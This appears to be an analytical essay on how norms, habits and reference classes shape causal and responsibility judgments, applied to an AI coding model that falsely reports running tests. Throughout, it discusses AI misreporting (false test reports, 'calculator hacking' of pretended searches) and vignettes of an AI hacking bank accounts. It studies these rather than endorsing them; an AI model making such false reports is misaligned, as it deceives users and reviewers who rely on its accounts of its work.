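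In the original story, the pens run out hours after the two people take theirs. By then, someone who takes a pen almost every time he passes the desk may have taken several, which would make him more of a cause simply because he had taken more pens. Sytsma and colleagues removed the delay from the story, and the effect of habit remained.

The sixth study detected no effect of the group's habits. It could have missed a small one, but it had many participants. If its ratings varied about as much as in these researchers' other experiments, with a standard deviation of about two points on a seven-point scale, comparing one half of the participants with the other would probably have revealed a difference of 0.4 points. Icard and colleagues found that unusual acts raised ratings by a full point when the outcome needed both agents. An effect that large from the group's habits is therefore unlikely,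 at least in this story.

These results go against the product ranking, which excuses a false report if such reports are common enough in the model's own record or among comparable models. If people judged models as they judged the pen-takers, they would call a model that habitually makes false reports *more* of a cause, and would ignore how comparable models behave.

### Is "caused" another word for "responsible"?

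In a 2020 follow-up, Sytsma repeated versions of the pen case but asked whether each person was "responsible for" the problem. The professor's own habits accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings of his responsibility, and the rule accounted for about 7%. The habits of professors in general had no detectable effect. The responsibility ratings did not differ significantly from earlier causation ratings.

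The responsibility view predicts this match, but the match does not prove it. Rose and Danks, in *Causation*, describe two rival explanations of why norms affect causal judgments. Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe hold that a norm violation makes people think of the alternative in which the norm was kept, and that this is a proper part of judging causes. Mark Alicke and his colleagues hold that the effect is a bias, in which observers want to blame someone for a bad outcome and adjust their causal judgment to justify the blame. The effect of habit is hard for Hitchcock and Knobe to explain, since an act that is out of character should bring the alternative to mind more easily, but it fits Alicke's account because habitual offenders attract blame. So the pen studies are better evidence against the abnormality theory than for the responsibility view in particular. If Alicke is right, we should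 not base a theory of causation on these judgments.

A person's own record does not always matter either. Livengood and colleagues told 269 people about Lauren, who logs in to a company computer system that crashes if anyone logs in. Participants read different information about how usual this was. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Lauren caused the crash, then rated it again after learning that company policy forbade her to log in.

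| Information about Lauren's logging in | Before learning of the policy | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 5.56 |
| Usual for her | 2.36 | 5.92 |
| Unusual for her | 2.93 | 5.72 |
| Usual for her group | 2.89 | 6.02 |
| Unusual for her group | 2.96 | 5.82 |

The policy raised the ratings by about three points, but neither kind of record made a relevant difference. Sytsma and colleagues had limited their prediction to agents who could reasonably be expected to know that harm might follow, so this result doesn't refute the responsibility view. Anyone who keeps taking pens can see that the pens will run out, but nothing in the story suggests that Lauren knows about the fault. Livengood and colleagues conclude that Halpern and Hitchcock should drop statistical norms for human agents, or at least rely on them much less, and treat whatever an agent is allowed to do as normal.

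### When the rare act counts for more

The evidence on the other side is also substantial. Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), in *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states*, call it a prominent finding that people tend to attribute more causality to atypical actions. They reproduce it in their own experiments and offer an explanation.

Kirfel and Lagnado (2019), in *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, showed 166 people animated films of an office with two coffee machines or two microwaves. All the staff know that the building saves energy on Fridays and that using both machines then causes a power failure. Henry uses one machine every day of the week, James uses the other only on Friday, and the power fails. Participants gave James a causal rating of 5.52 on a seven-point scale and Henry 4.54. When James also used his machine every day, the two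 got similar ratings. Participants thus judged the person who departed from his own habits to be the stronger cause, which is the reverse of the pen result.

But James had also seen Henry use a machine all week and could expect him to do so again, whereas Henry had never seen James use one. Participants agreed much more strongly that James knew what Henry would do (5.83) than that Henry knew what James would do (2.37). Kirfel and Lagnado therefore gave 152 new participants a version in which the two men were on separate floors and had never met. The difference in causal ratings was no longer significant. Kirfel and Lagnado's "epistemic hypothesis" is that people see a rare act as more of a cause because the person who performs it is better able to foresee the result.

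A third experiment, with 154 people, comes closer to separating an agent's record from a group's. Dan uses one machine all week. Sam uses the other from Monday to Thursday, and Eddie uses it on Friday. Using that machine is new for Eddie but routine for the office. Participants still rated Eddie higher than Dan, 5.05 against 4.48, though the gap was smaller than the one between James and Henry. Among the 98 participants who thought Dan and Eddie had equal reason to expect someone at the other machine, the gap was 0.29 points and not significant. This subgroup result is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because the subgroup's members were not chosen at random and a smaller sample makes any gap harder to detect.

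Kirfel and Lagnado (2018) give more direct evidence about knowledge in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*. They told 453 people about Tom, who parks in a town's central spaces every day, and Ben, who parks there only on Fridays. Together their cars block a delivery truck. When a sign had warned both drivers that the truck came on Fridays, participants rated Ben 6.07 and Tom 4.86 on a scale from 0 to 10. Without the sign, the two ratings did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, with 735 people, the truck might come on any day, and the ratings of rare and regular parkers did not differ overall. Deceiving a user is more like the second experiment, since a careful reviewer may or may not check a false report.

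Suppose the model in the coding example can read a log showing that the reviewer usually skips the check. Under the epistemic hypothesis, people may judge the model more of a cause because it has good reason to expect a false report to succeed. The rate of skipped checks in the rest of the industry would matter only if the model had access to it.

### Why the results might conflict

The pen and coffee stories have the same causal structure, since each outcome needs both people's acts. Both sets of experiments also varied a person's own record. Yet people judged the habitual agent to be the stronger cause in the pen story and the weaker cause in the coffee story. This may be because only the pen habit is harmful. Taking pens uses up a supply, so the habit makes a shortage more likely, while making coffee from Monday to Thursday harms nobody. If anyone in the coffee story looks reckless, it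 is the man who starts using a machine on the one day when doing so is risky.

The wording of the questions can also change the answers. When Livengood and colleagues asked whether the system crashed "because Lauren logged in", the average rating was 4.03, against 2.70 for "Lauren caused the system to crash". This weakens the evidence from the game with a coin and two dice, where participants judged whether Alex won "because of" the coin flip. The difference in wording does not explain the conflict between the pen and coffee experiments, because researchers asked who caused the outcome in both.

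People may be judging who should have foreseen the harm, which would explain both results. A habitual pen-taker should have foreseen it, and so should someone who had watched a colleague use the other coffee machine all week. On this interpretation, frequency has no fixed effect on causal judgment and matters only as evidence of foresight or recklessness. This would also explain why Lauren's record made no difference. The interpretation is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied both the harmfulness of a habit and the agents' knowledge of each other.

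### Judgments about AI systems

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies on how people judge causation when a human and an AI system both contribute to harm. Participants in Britain and the United States read about a user and an AI whose actions led to thefts from bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI as causes on a scale from 0 to 100, and also rated blame, foreseeability and how likely the thefts would have been without each of them.

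In the first study, a user asked the AI to make money, and it did so by hacking the accounts. The 50 participants gave average causal ratings of 80.4 to the AI and 42.2 to the user. The second study, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions.

| Who decided | Rating of the AI | Rating of the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
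| The AI chose both | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The AI's rating rose when it chose the illegal method itself, but did not rise further when it also chose the goal. The third study reversed the roles, with an AI instructing a human. When the AI told the human to hack bank accounts, participants still rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, as they had when the human gave that order. The fourth study added the AI's developer. Participants gave a causal rating of 77.9 to a developer that released the AI despite finding in testing that it could attack banks. Adding a developer lowered the user's ratings but had little effect on the AI's.

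None of the five studies varied typicality. Participants did not learn whether this AI had hacked accounts before or whether other AI systems did. Carro and Lagnado did not measure any assumptions participants may have had about this. The studies also concern theft rather than deception, but they suggest that people consider an AI's autonomy and intent when judging causes. In the first study, 26% of participants' explanations referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy and 18% to norm violations.

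A model's record of false reports could make a new one seem more or less of a cause, depending on whether people see the model as an agent or a machine. Sytsma has suggested that people may see a machine component's departure from its usual behavior as a violation of how it ought to work. If people see the model as a machine, its first false report might then look like a malfunction and seem more of a cause than its hundredth. If they see it as an agent, the hundredth might instead look like a vice and seem more of a cause. An experiment could test this by telling participants how often the model and comparable models have made false reports, and varying whether the story presents the model as an assistant with goals or as software.

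### What counts as the same agent?

Anyone who ran that experiment would have to decide which acts belong to the model's own record. The answer is obvious for Professor Smith, but for a language model "the agent" could mean at least four things, and each would divide the same acts differently.

| The agent | Its own record | Its group |
|---|---|---|
| One run | What it has already done in this conversation or task | Other runs of the same weights |
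| One set of weights | All runs of those weights | Earlier versions and other developers' models |
| One product | All runs of every version sold under that name | Other products |
| A model family | All runs of every model in the series | Other families |

Treating one run as the agent fits the epistemic hypothesis, because a run often has no access to what happened in other conversations. But a run seldom lasts long enough to have a record, so almost every false report would be the agent's first. The same false report in hundreds of thousands of other runs would count as group behavior, which participants in the pen studies ignored.

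A set of weights can have stable tendencies, which makes it more like a person with habits. Its tendencies may also change with its instructions, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they changed the AI's name in a test of Claude Sonnet 4. If we treat each character as a separate agent, one set of weights can produce two agents with very different records.

Users mostly know the product, so they still see it as ChatGPT after OpenAI replaces the model behind it, and its past behavior may affect how they judge its next false answer. Calculator hacking (pretending to have run a search) began with GPT-5.1, so when OpenAI released GPT-5.4, ChatGPT already had a record of it, but the new model had no record in public use. If people judge an agent only by its own record, GPT-5.1's conduct is fully relevant when they treat ChatGPT as the agent and irrelevant when they treat GPT-5.4 as the agent.

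Even then, people might not see a habit. The pen studies contrasted people who took pens almost every time with people who rarely did. But calculator hacking was very rare in both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and no experiment described here shows how people respond to a difference between two such small rates.

Treating a whole model family as the agent gives the longest record but the least fair one, because a careless model's lies would count against a more honest model from the same series. Comparable models from the same developer, which seemed to provide a population-level norm, would also become part of the agent's own past.

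Describing an AI system as separate parts can also change how people judge its user. In their fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78.4, the language model 68.7 and the user 25.0. That is about half the 50.9 the user received for the same request in the second study, where the story presented the AI as a single system. The two user ratings come from different groups of participants, but the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance.

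The jaywalking argument counts a habit against someone because it made harm more likely over time, which gives some guidance about which agent to choose. A single short run has hardly any opportunity to form a habit, while a set of weights or a product can repeat the same false report thousands of times. But a jaywalker can also notice the habit and stop. Weights that stay fixed after release cannot change in response to their own record, though the company that runs the product can find the pattern in its logs and replace the weights.

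## How should a reference class be chosen, and can one do without it?

A company that can replace a model's weights and a user deciding whether to believe the model's next report need different things from a causal judgment, so one answer to the reference-class problem is to choose the class that suits the judgment's purpose. Other answers are to choose the class that predicts best, keep several classes at once, or judge responsibility without frequencies. The false test report is useful for comparing these answers because the choice of class can change whether it is rarer than the reviewers' skipped checks. Its invented rate ranges from 0.002 in all deployment logs to 0.60 in runs with failing tests, while reviewers skip their checks at a rate of 0.20.

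### What is the judgment for?

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask why people need the concept of actual causation when structural equations already show what would happen under any intervention. They answer that we can use the equations to find everything we *could* change to avoid an outcome, but we need judgments of actual causation to pick out what we *should* change. A student who got an F would have avoided it if a lion had eaten her teacher, and also if she had drunk less the night before, but she can act only on the second. In the pen story, the receptionist would still have had a pen if the professor had obeyed the rule, or if only the professor had taken a pen. Correcting the professor's behavior seems more suitable, and people name him as the cause.

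Hitchcock and Knobe offer this purpose as a reason for having a concept of causation that is sensitive to norms, not as something people have in mind when they judge causes. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives a different reason. As Halpern and Hitchcock describe her view, causal judgments pick out dependences that carry over to other situations, so it makes sense to focus on what makes a difference in normal circumstances.

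Neither account includes a formula, but Lombrozo's idea is easy to apply to the coding example. Replacing a false report with an honest one prevents a false belief only if the reviewer skips the check, which happens in a share n of cases. Restoring a skipped check prevents a false belief only if the model's report is false, which happens in a share d of cases. If the two acts are independent, the report's influence carries over to more cases when n is greater than d, which is also the condition under which the report outranked the omission. This gives the product ranking a rationale and suggests a reference class consisting of the situations in which somebody will act on the verdict.

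For a developer, those are all the tasks the model will do after the fix. The developer can use runs with failing tests to find where to work. If the model makes false reports in 600 of 1,000 such runs and reviewers miss a fifth of them, a complete fix would prevent 120 false beliefs, compared with 0.4 per 1,000 responses across all the logs. Yet runs with failing tests are the only one of the five classes in which the false report is not a cause under the product ranking, so a developer who followed that verdict would leave the model unchanged and blame the reviewers. The fine-tuning demonstrations are a better standard for deciding whether something is wrong, because the developer chose them to show how the model should behave, though they may predict its actual behavior badly.

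None of the five classes gives quite the forecast a user needs. The user can't tell whether a task belongs among the runs with failing tests, since the tests were meant to reveal that, but can see that the model has reported success. Suppose the code would fail in 10 of 100 tasks, and the model falsely reports success in 6 of those and truthfully reports success in the other 90. Then 6 of its 96 reports of success are false, or about 6%. Rerunning the tests is worthwhile if believing a false report would be more than 16 times as bad as rerunning them.

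A court's decision about a single past event also affects what other people do later. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that the party who caused a harm is the one who could have avoided it at the least cost, so that liability gives that party an incentive to avoid such harms. Hitchcock and Knobe see a resemblance to their own account but say their criteria have nothing to do with economic cost. Under Calabresi's proposal, a court would compare the cost of making the model honest with the cost of checking its reports, and would not have to decide which act was more normal. A court that asked what it could reasonably expect of the developer might instead look at comparable models. At the comparable models' rate of 0.45, the reviewer's omission is the stronger cause, though those models may share a fault.

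So the developer, the user and the court have good reasons to use different frequencies for the same false belief. They are asking different questions, so they don't contradict one another. But this doesn't help when the developer and the reviewer argue over one verdict before the same court.

### Which class predicts best?

An old statistical answer is to use the most specific class for which we have reliable data, a rule Roth and Tolbert trace to Reichenbach. One of their examples shows its appeal. At the Cosmos Club in Washington, a woman handed her coat check to the black historian John Hope Franklin and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so her guess that he was an attendant might have been statistically reasonable if she had known nothing else about him. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and anyone who used that detail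 would not have mistaken Franklin for one.

Judging a model by other models' behavior can ignore its own record in the same way. Of the five classes, the most specific one drawn from the model's own behavior is the set of runs with failing tests. About 100 runs would be enough to distinguish a rate of 0.60 from 0.50 with reasonable confidence.

The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts treat the choice of a reference class as a problem of model selection, for which statisticians already have methods. One such method, the Akaike information criterion, gives each way of dividing the data a score of

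AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of rates we estimate and L is the probability that those rates give to the data. A lower score is better, so dividing the data further has to improve the fit enough to justify the extra rate.

Suppose a developer has logs of 100,000 responses with 200 false reports, 180 of which come from 300 runs with failing tests. Using a single rate for all responses gives a score of 2,887, where lower is better. Using one rate for the runs with failing tests and another for everything else lowers the score to 788. Now suppose 93 of the false reports came from the 150 runs with failing tests in the first half of the week, and 87 from the 150 in the second half. Giving each half its own rate raises the score to 790, so the criterion favors a single rate for all 300 runs. However, the criterion can't be used to choose between deployment logs and pretraining text,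 because it only compares ways of describing the same data.

Reichenbach's rule and the Akaike criterion both favor the class in which the false report is not a cause. This is to be expected, because a good forecast gives a high probability to what actually happens. The class that best predicts the model's acts therefore tends to be one in which those acts were likely. Like the exact-context frequency, such a class is useful for prediction but is a poor standard of normality.

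### Does the problem disappear at scale?

Roth and Tolbert prove that two sets of predictions cannot keep disagreeing about many cases if there is enough data. Suppose two statistical models both match the observed frequencies in every class anyone has checked, but the probabilities they assign differ by more than ε in at least a share ε of cases. We divide these disputed cases into those where the first model's prediction is higher and those where it is lower. One group must contain at least ε/2 of all cases. In that group, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one model must miss the true frequency by more than ε/2.

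That group is a new reference class on which we have shown a model to be wrong. Correcting the model there reduces its average squared error, which cannot fall below zero, so the process has to end. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the two models start with average squared errors of at most 0.1. About 800 rounds and 34,000 data points should then bring them within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. These figures omit constant factors, so they are only orders of magnitude.

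Suppose one auditor predicts that the coding model will make false reports in 45% of runs with failing tests, because comparable models do, and another predicts 60% from the model's own logs. New runs will show which auditor is wrong. But even if the auditors agreed on every forecast, they could still disagree about what is normal. They could both accept that comparable models make false reports 45% of the time and that this model does so 60% of the time, and no amount of data would show which rate should be the standard. A dispute about who caused one user's false belief also concerns a single case, which Roth and Tolbert's result does not cover.

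Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, every probability comes from a prediction method, made up of a way of describing cases and a rule for turning descriptions into numbers. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure presumably based on data on women with a particular gene mutation. Höltgen accepts that this was her own risk, but only relative to the method, and says the same of every other probability.

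A prediction method is useful if it is calibrated, which means that its predictions for a set of events add up to the number of those events that occur:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_m,

where p is the prediction for each of m events and y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Different methods are calibrated on different sets, so we can choose one that suits the sets we care about. In the 100,000 responses above, a single rate of 0.002 correctly predicts 200 false reports. But it predicts fewer than one in the 300 runs with failing tests, where there were 180. A developer that loses the same amount from every false report can use the single rate. If false reports about broken code cost more, the developer needs separate rates.

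Höltgen's argument seems right about forecasts. But a statement that the false report was normal for the model is not a forecast, and nothing that happens later can show whether it was calibrated. Höltgen also admits that single predictions are harder to justify, especially when stakes are high and similar cases are few, and suggests evaluating policies instead of single actions. That advice applies here, since we can judge a rule for choosing reference classes by what would happen if courts and developers applied it to every incident. A rule that always chose the most predictive class would do badly, because it would excuse any sufficiently well-documented habit.

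### Keeping all five classes

If no single class is clearly right, we could count one world as at least as normal as another only when it is so in all five classes. This ordering is still a partial preorder, so it fits Halpern and Hitchcock's theory. In the coding example, the witness for the report is more normal than the actual world in four classes, but less normal in the fifth, the runs with failing tests. The two worlds are then incomparable, so the report has no admissible witness and only the omission is a cause. Under this rule, someone could excuse the model by finding a single class in which false reports are common.

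Less demanding rules give different results.

| Rule | Is the report a cause? | Stronger cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five classes must agree | No | Omission |
| A majority of the five classes decides | Yes | Omission |
| A majority decides, with three months of deployment logs counted as three classes | Yes | Report |
| Use the average of the five rates (0.27) | Yes | Omission |

The third row uses the same records as the second but counts the deployment logs three times. Majority voting can also fail to produce an ordering. If three classes rank three worlds as s ≻ t ≻ r, t ≻ r ≻ s and r ≻ s ≻ t, then a majority ranks s above t, t above r, and r above s, which is a cycle and therefore not a normality ordering.

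The alternative is to give a separate verdict for each class. The false report is a cause in four of the five classes and the stronger cause in two of them (the fine-tuning demonstrations and all deployment logs). On Beckers and Vennekens' measure, the report's strength ranges from 0.40 to 0.998, while the omission's is always 0.80. Separate verdicts don't give a court the single verdict it needs, but they show which findings depend on the choice of class. The reviewer's omission is a cause in all five classes. When a web page repeated the falsehood, the report and the page were also both causes in all five under the product ranking, so reaching that verdict wouldn't require choosing a class.

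### Choosing the class after the event

Once the harm has happened, each side knows which reference class would help it. The developer will propose the runs with failing tests, and the reviewer's employer will propose the fine-tuning demonstrations. Halpern and Hitchcock expect lawyers to defend their choice of norms, but an accurate frequency is easy to defend.

A party that can search the logs is in a still better position. Suppose the model makes false reports in 40% of coding tasks whatever the circumstances, so its report counts as a cause under the product ranking. After a dispute begins, the developer finds 20 ways to group the disputed task with ten others, such as by programming language or hour of the day, and none of the other tasks appears in more than one group. Each group of ten has about a 17% chance of containing at least six false reports, a majority, by luck. The chance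 that at least one of the 20 groups does is about 97%, and the developer can present that group as the proper reference class, in which a false report was normal. Requiring 100 tasks in each group would reduce the chance of finding such a majority to just under 30%, which is still a high chance of reaching a verdict by luck.

Naming the class before anything goes wrong would prevent this kind of search. But a developer could name a class with a high rate from the start, so a customer, an insurer or a regulator would have to agree to the choice.

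### Does a reputation for negligence help?

Livengood's unreliable neighbor raises a similar problem, except that she creates the favorable frequency herself. Suppose she keeps one in five of her promises to water the flowers, and the flowers die after she breaks one during a hot week. If we rank worlds by her own record, the world in which she waters them is less normal than the actual one, so her omission is not a cause of their death. If she had kept four in five of these promises, her omission would have been a cause.

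Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that people would blame the homeowner in part for relying on her, and we can add that choice to the calculation. Suppose one homeowner in ten relies on a neighbor known to be unreliable, and that a reliable neighbor would have watered the flowers 95% of the time. The product ranking then gives

- actual world (unreliable neighbor, no watering): 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- witness for the omission (unreliable neighbor, watering): 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
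- witness for the choice (reliable neighbor, watering): 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The homeowner's choice is a cause and the neighbor's omission is not, which goes further than Halpern and Hitchcock's reply that the neighbor is only *less* of a cause. Beckers and Vennekens' measure fits that reply better. It gives the homeowner's choice a strength of about 0.86 and the neighbor's omission a strength of 0.2. Her omission would have had a strength of 0.8 if she had been reliable, so a bad reputation still makes her count as less of a cause.

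Experiments give some reason to doubt that people would agree. In the pen studies, participants judged habitual pen-takers to be more of a cause, while in the coffee-machine studies they gave more weight to someone who could foresee the outcome. People might therefore rate the homeowner higher for knowing about the neighbor's record without rating the neighbor lower. But ratings of the assistant in the pen story depended partly on what the professor was allowed to do, so the neighbor's rating might still fall. None of these experiments tested a broken promise by someone known for breaking promises.

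A reputation also changes what others should do only if they know about it. The homeowner has reason to ask somebody else only if she has heard about the neighbor. A high rate of false reports that appears only in a developer's private logs gives a user no reason to arrange a second check. If a model's record is to shift responsibility to the user, the reference class should include only behavior the user could have known about. Even with this restriction, a developer has an incentive to publish a fault instead of fixing it.

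### Using norms instead of frequencies

A prescriptive norm removes that incentive, because a promise or a rule does not become weaker when someone often breaks it. Beckers and Vennekens show the difference with the pen story, where professors and assistants both typically take pens, with probabilities of 0.7 for the professor and 0.8 for the assistant. Their measure then gives the professor a causal strength of 0.3 and the assistant 0.2. Replacing the professor's 0.7 with a norm close to zero raises his strength to almost 1 and leaves the assistant's at 0.2, which is much closer to how participants judged them.

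A drawback of using norms is that two acts rank equally when both break a strict norm, as the false report and the skipped check did. Users also can't learn from norms how often to expect a false report.

We must be able to apply the norm before deciding what caused the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock note that their analysis of the pen story works because the department had a policy about who could take pens. If the rule had been "don't cause problems", we would have to know who caused the problem before we could tell who had broken the rule. A rule against deceiving users has a similar problem under Ward and colleagues' definition, since deception requires that the model intentionally caused the user's decision. The rule "Do not report a test that you did not run" avoids this circularity, because we can check a record of the model's actions to see whether it ran the test.

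Such rules are harder to write for other misleading behavior. A model that presents uncertain information as certain is misleading, but how much doubt it should express depends on the subject and the reader. Whoever sets the standard may look at how other models express doubt, and would then need a reference class again.

### Grading responsibility without normality

Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 a degree of responsibility that uses neither frequencies nor norms. It is

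1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things we have to change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. When the model makes a false report and the reviewer skips the check, the false belief already depends on both, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. When a web page repeats the falsehood, we have to remove the page's statement before the belief depends on the report. Then k is 1 and each statement has a degree of 1/2. If three pages repeat it, the model's degree falls to 1/4.

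These degrees are the same in all five reference classes, but they lose the distinctions that normality was meant to add. Under them, oxygen is as responsible for a fire as the match is. With the simple equation for the poisoned coffee, the antidote gets a degree of 1/2 for the person's survival even though nothing threatened it, the same degree the lightning gets for the forest fire.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for investigating harm caused by teams of AI agents and robots, combines this measure with separate judgments about duty. Each agent signs its messages and cites the ones it acted on, and the system stores them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, which should also exclude an antidote that had no poison to counteract. It then grades the remaining causes and reruns events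 without each one to check whether the harm would have been less likely. Finally, it judges an agent culpable only if the agent both violated a duty and contributed to the outcome.

In the coding example, the model and the reviewer would each be culpable to degree 1 if the model had a duty to report honestly and the reviewer had a duty to check. Audita doesn't rank them, and its degrees don't have to add up to 1. Such shared responsibility was common in Du and Chen's tests, in which a team of language models solved school mathematics problems. The team had three solvers and an aggregator with a duty to combine their answers properly. In 138 of 145 failures, the solver that made the error and the aggregator were joint causes.

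The duties also improved the system's accuracy. Du and Chen measured the total difference between each method's degrees of responsibility and the correct ones. This difference averaged 0.589 for a language model asked to name the culprit, 0.408 for Audita without duties, and 0.159 for a version with duties that had no access to the correct answers to the problems. But Du and Chen calculated the correct degrees using duties and Chockler and Halpern's measure, so the comparison favors a system built on both and does not show that the measure is the right account of responsibility.

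Another of their tests, more relevant to frequencies, simulated 300 accidents in which no agent was at fault. A statistical detector that looked for the most unusual message assigned blame every time, since some message is always the most unusual. Language models asked to judge the accidents also named an agent every time, even though they could answer "NONE", while Audita never assigned blame. Halpern and Hitchcock's theory is less crude than the detector because it considers normality only for events on which the outcome depends. Still, an investigator who began by looking for rare behavior could make the same mistake as the detector.

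Judging agents by causation without norms can also mislead. Du and Chen describe an insider who issues a harmful command only if another agent has sent its usual, harmless message. The harm depends on that message, so its innocent sender gets a degree of 1. Under Audita, the sender still isn't culpable, because it violated no duty.

Audita needs no reference class for its causal degrees, but its verdicts depend heavily on which duties apply. When Du and Chen changed the duty standard and kept the causal facts fixed, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of verdicts. They conclude that a verdict should always be reported with its standard. Audita can use a written specification or a "reasonable-agent standard". Somebody must declare the reasonable-agent standard in a form that depends only on the agent's own messages and the inputs it acted on. Whoever writes it still has to decide what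 a reasonable model does when it cannot run a test, and may well start by finding out what most models do.
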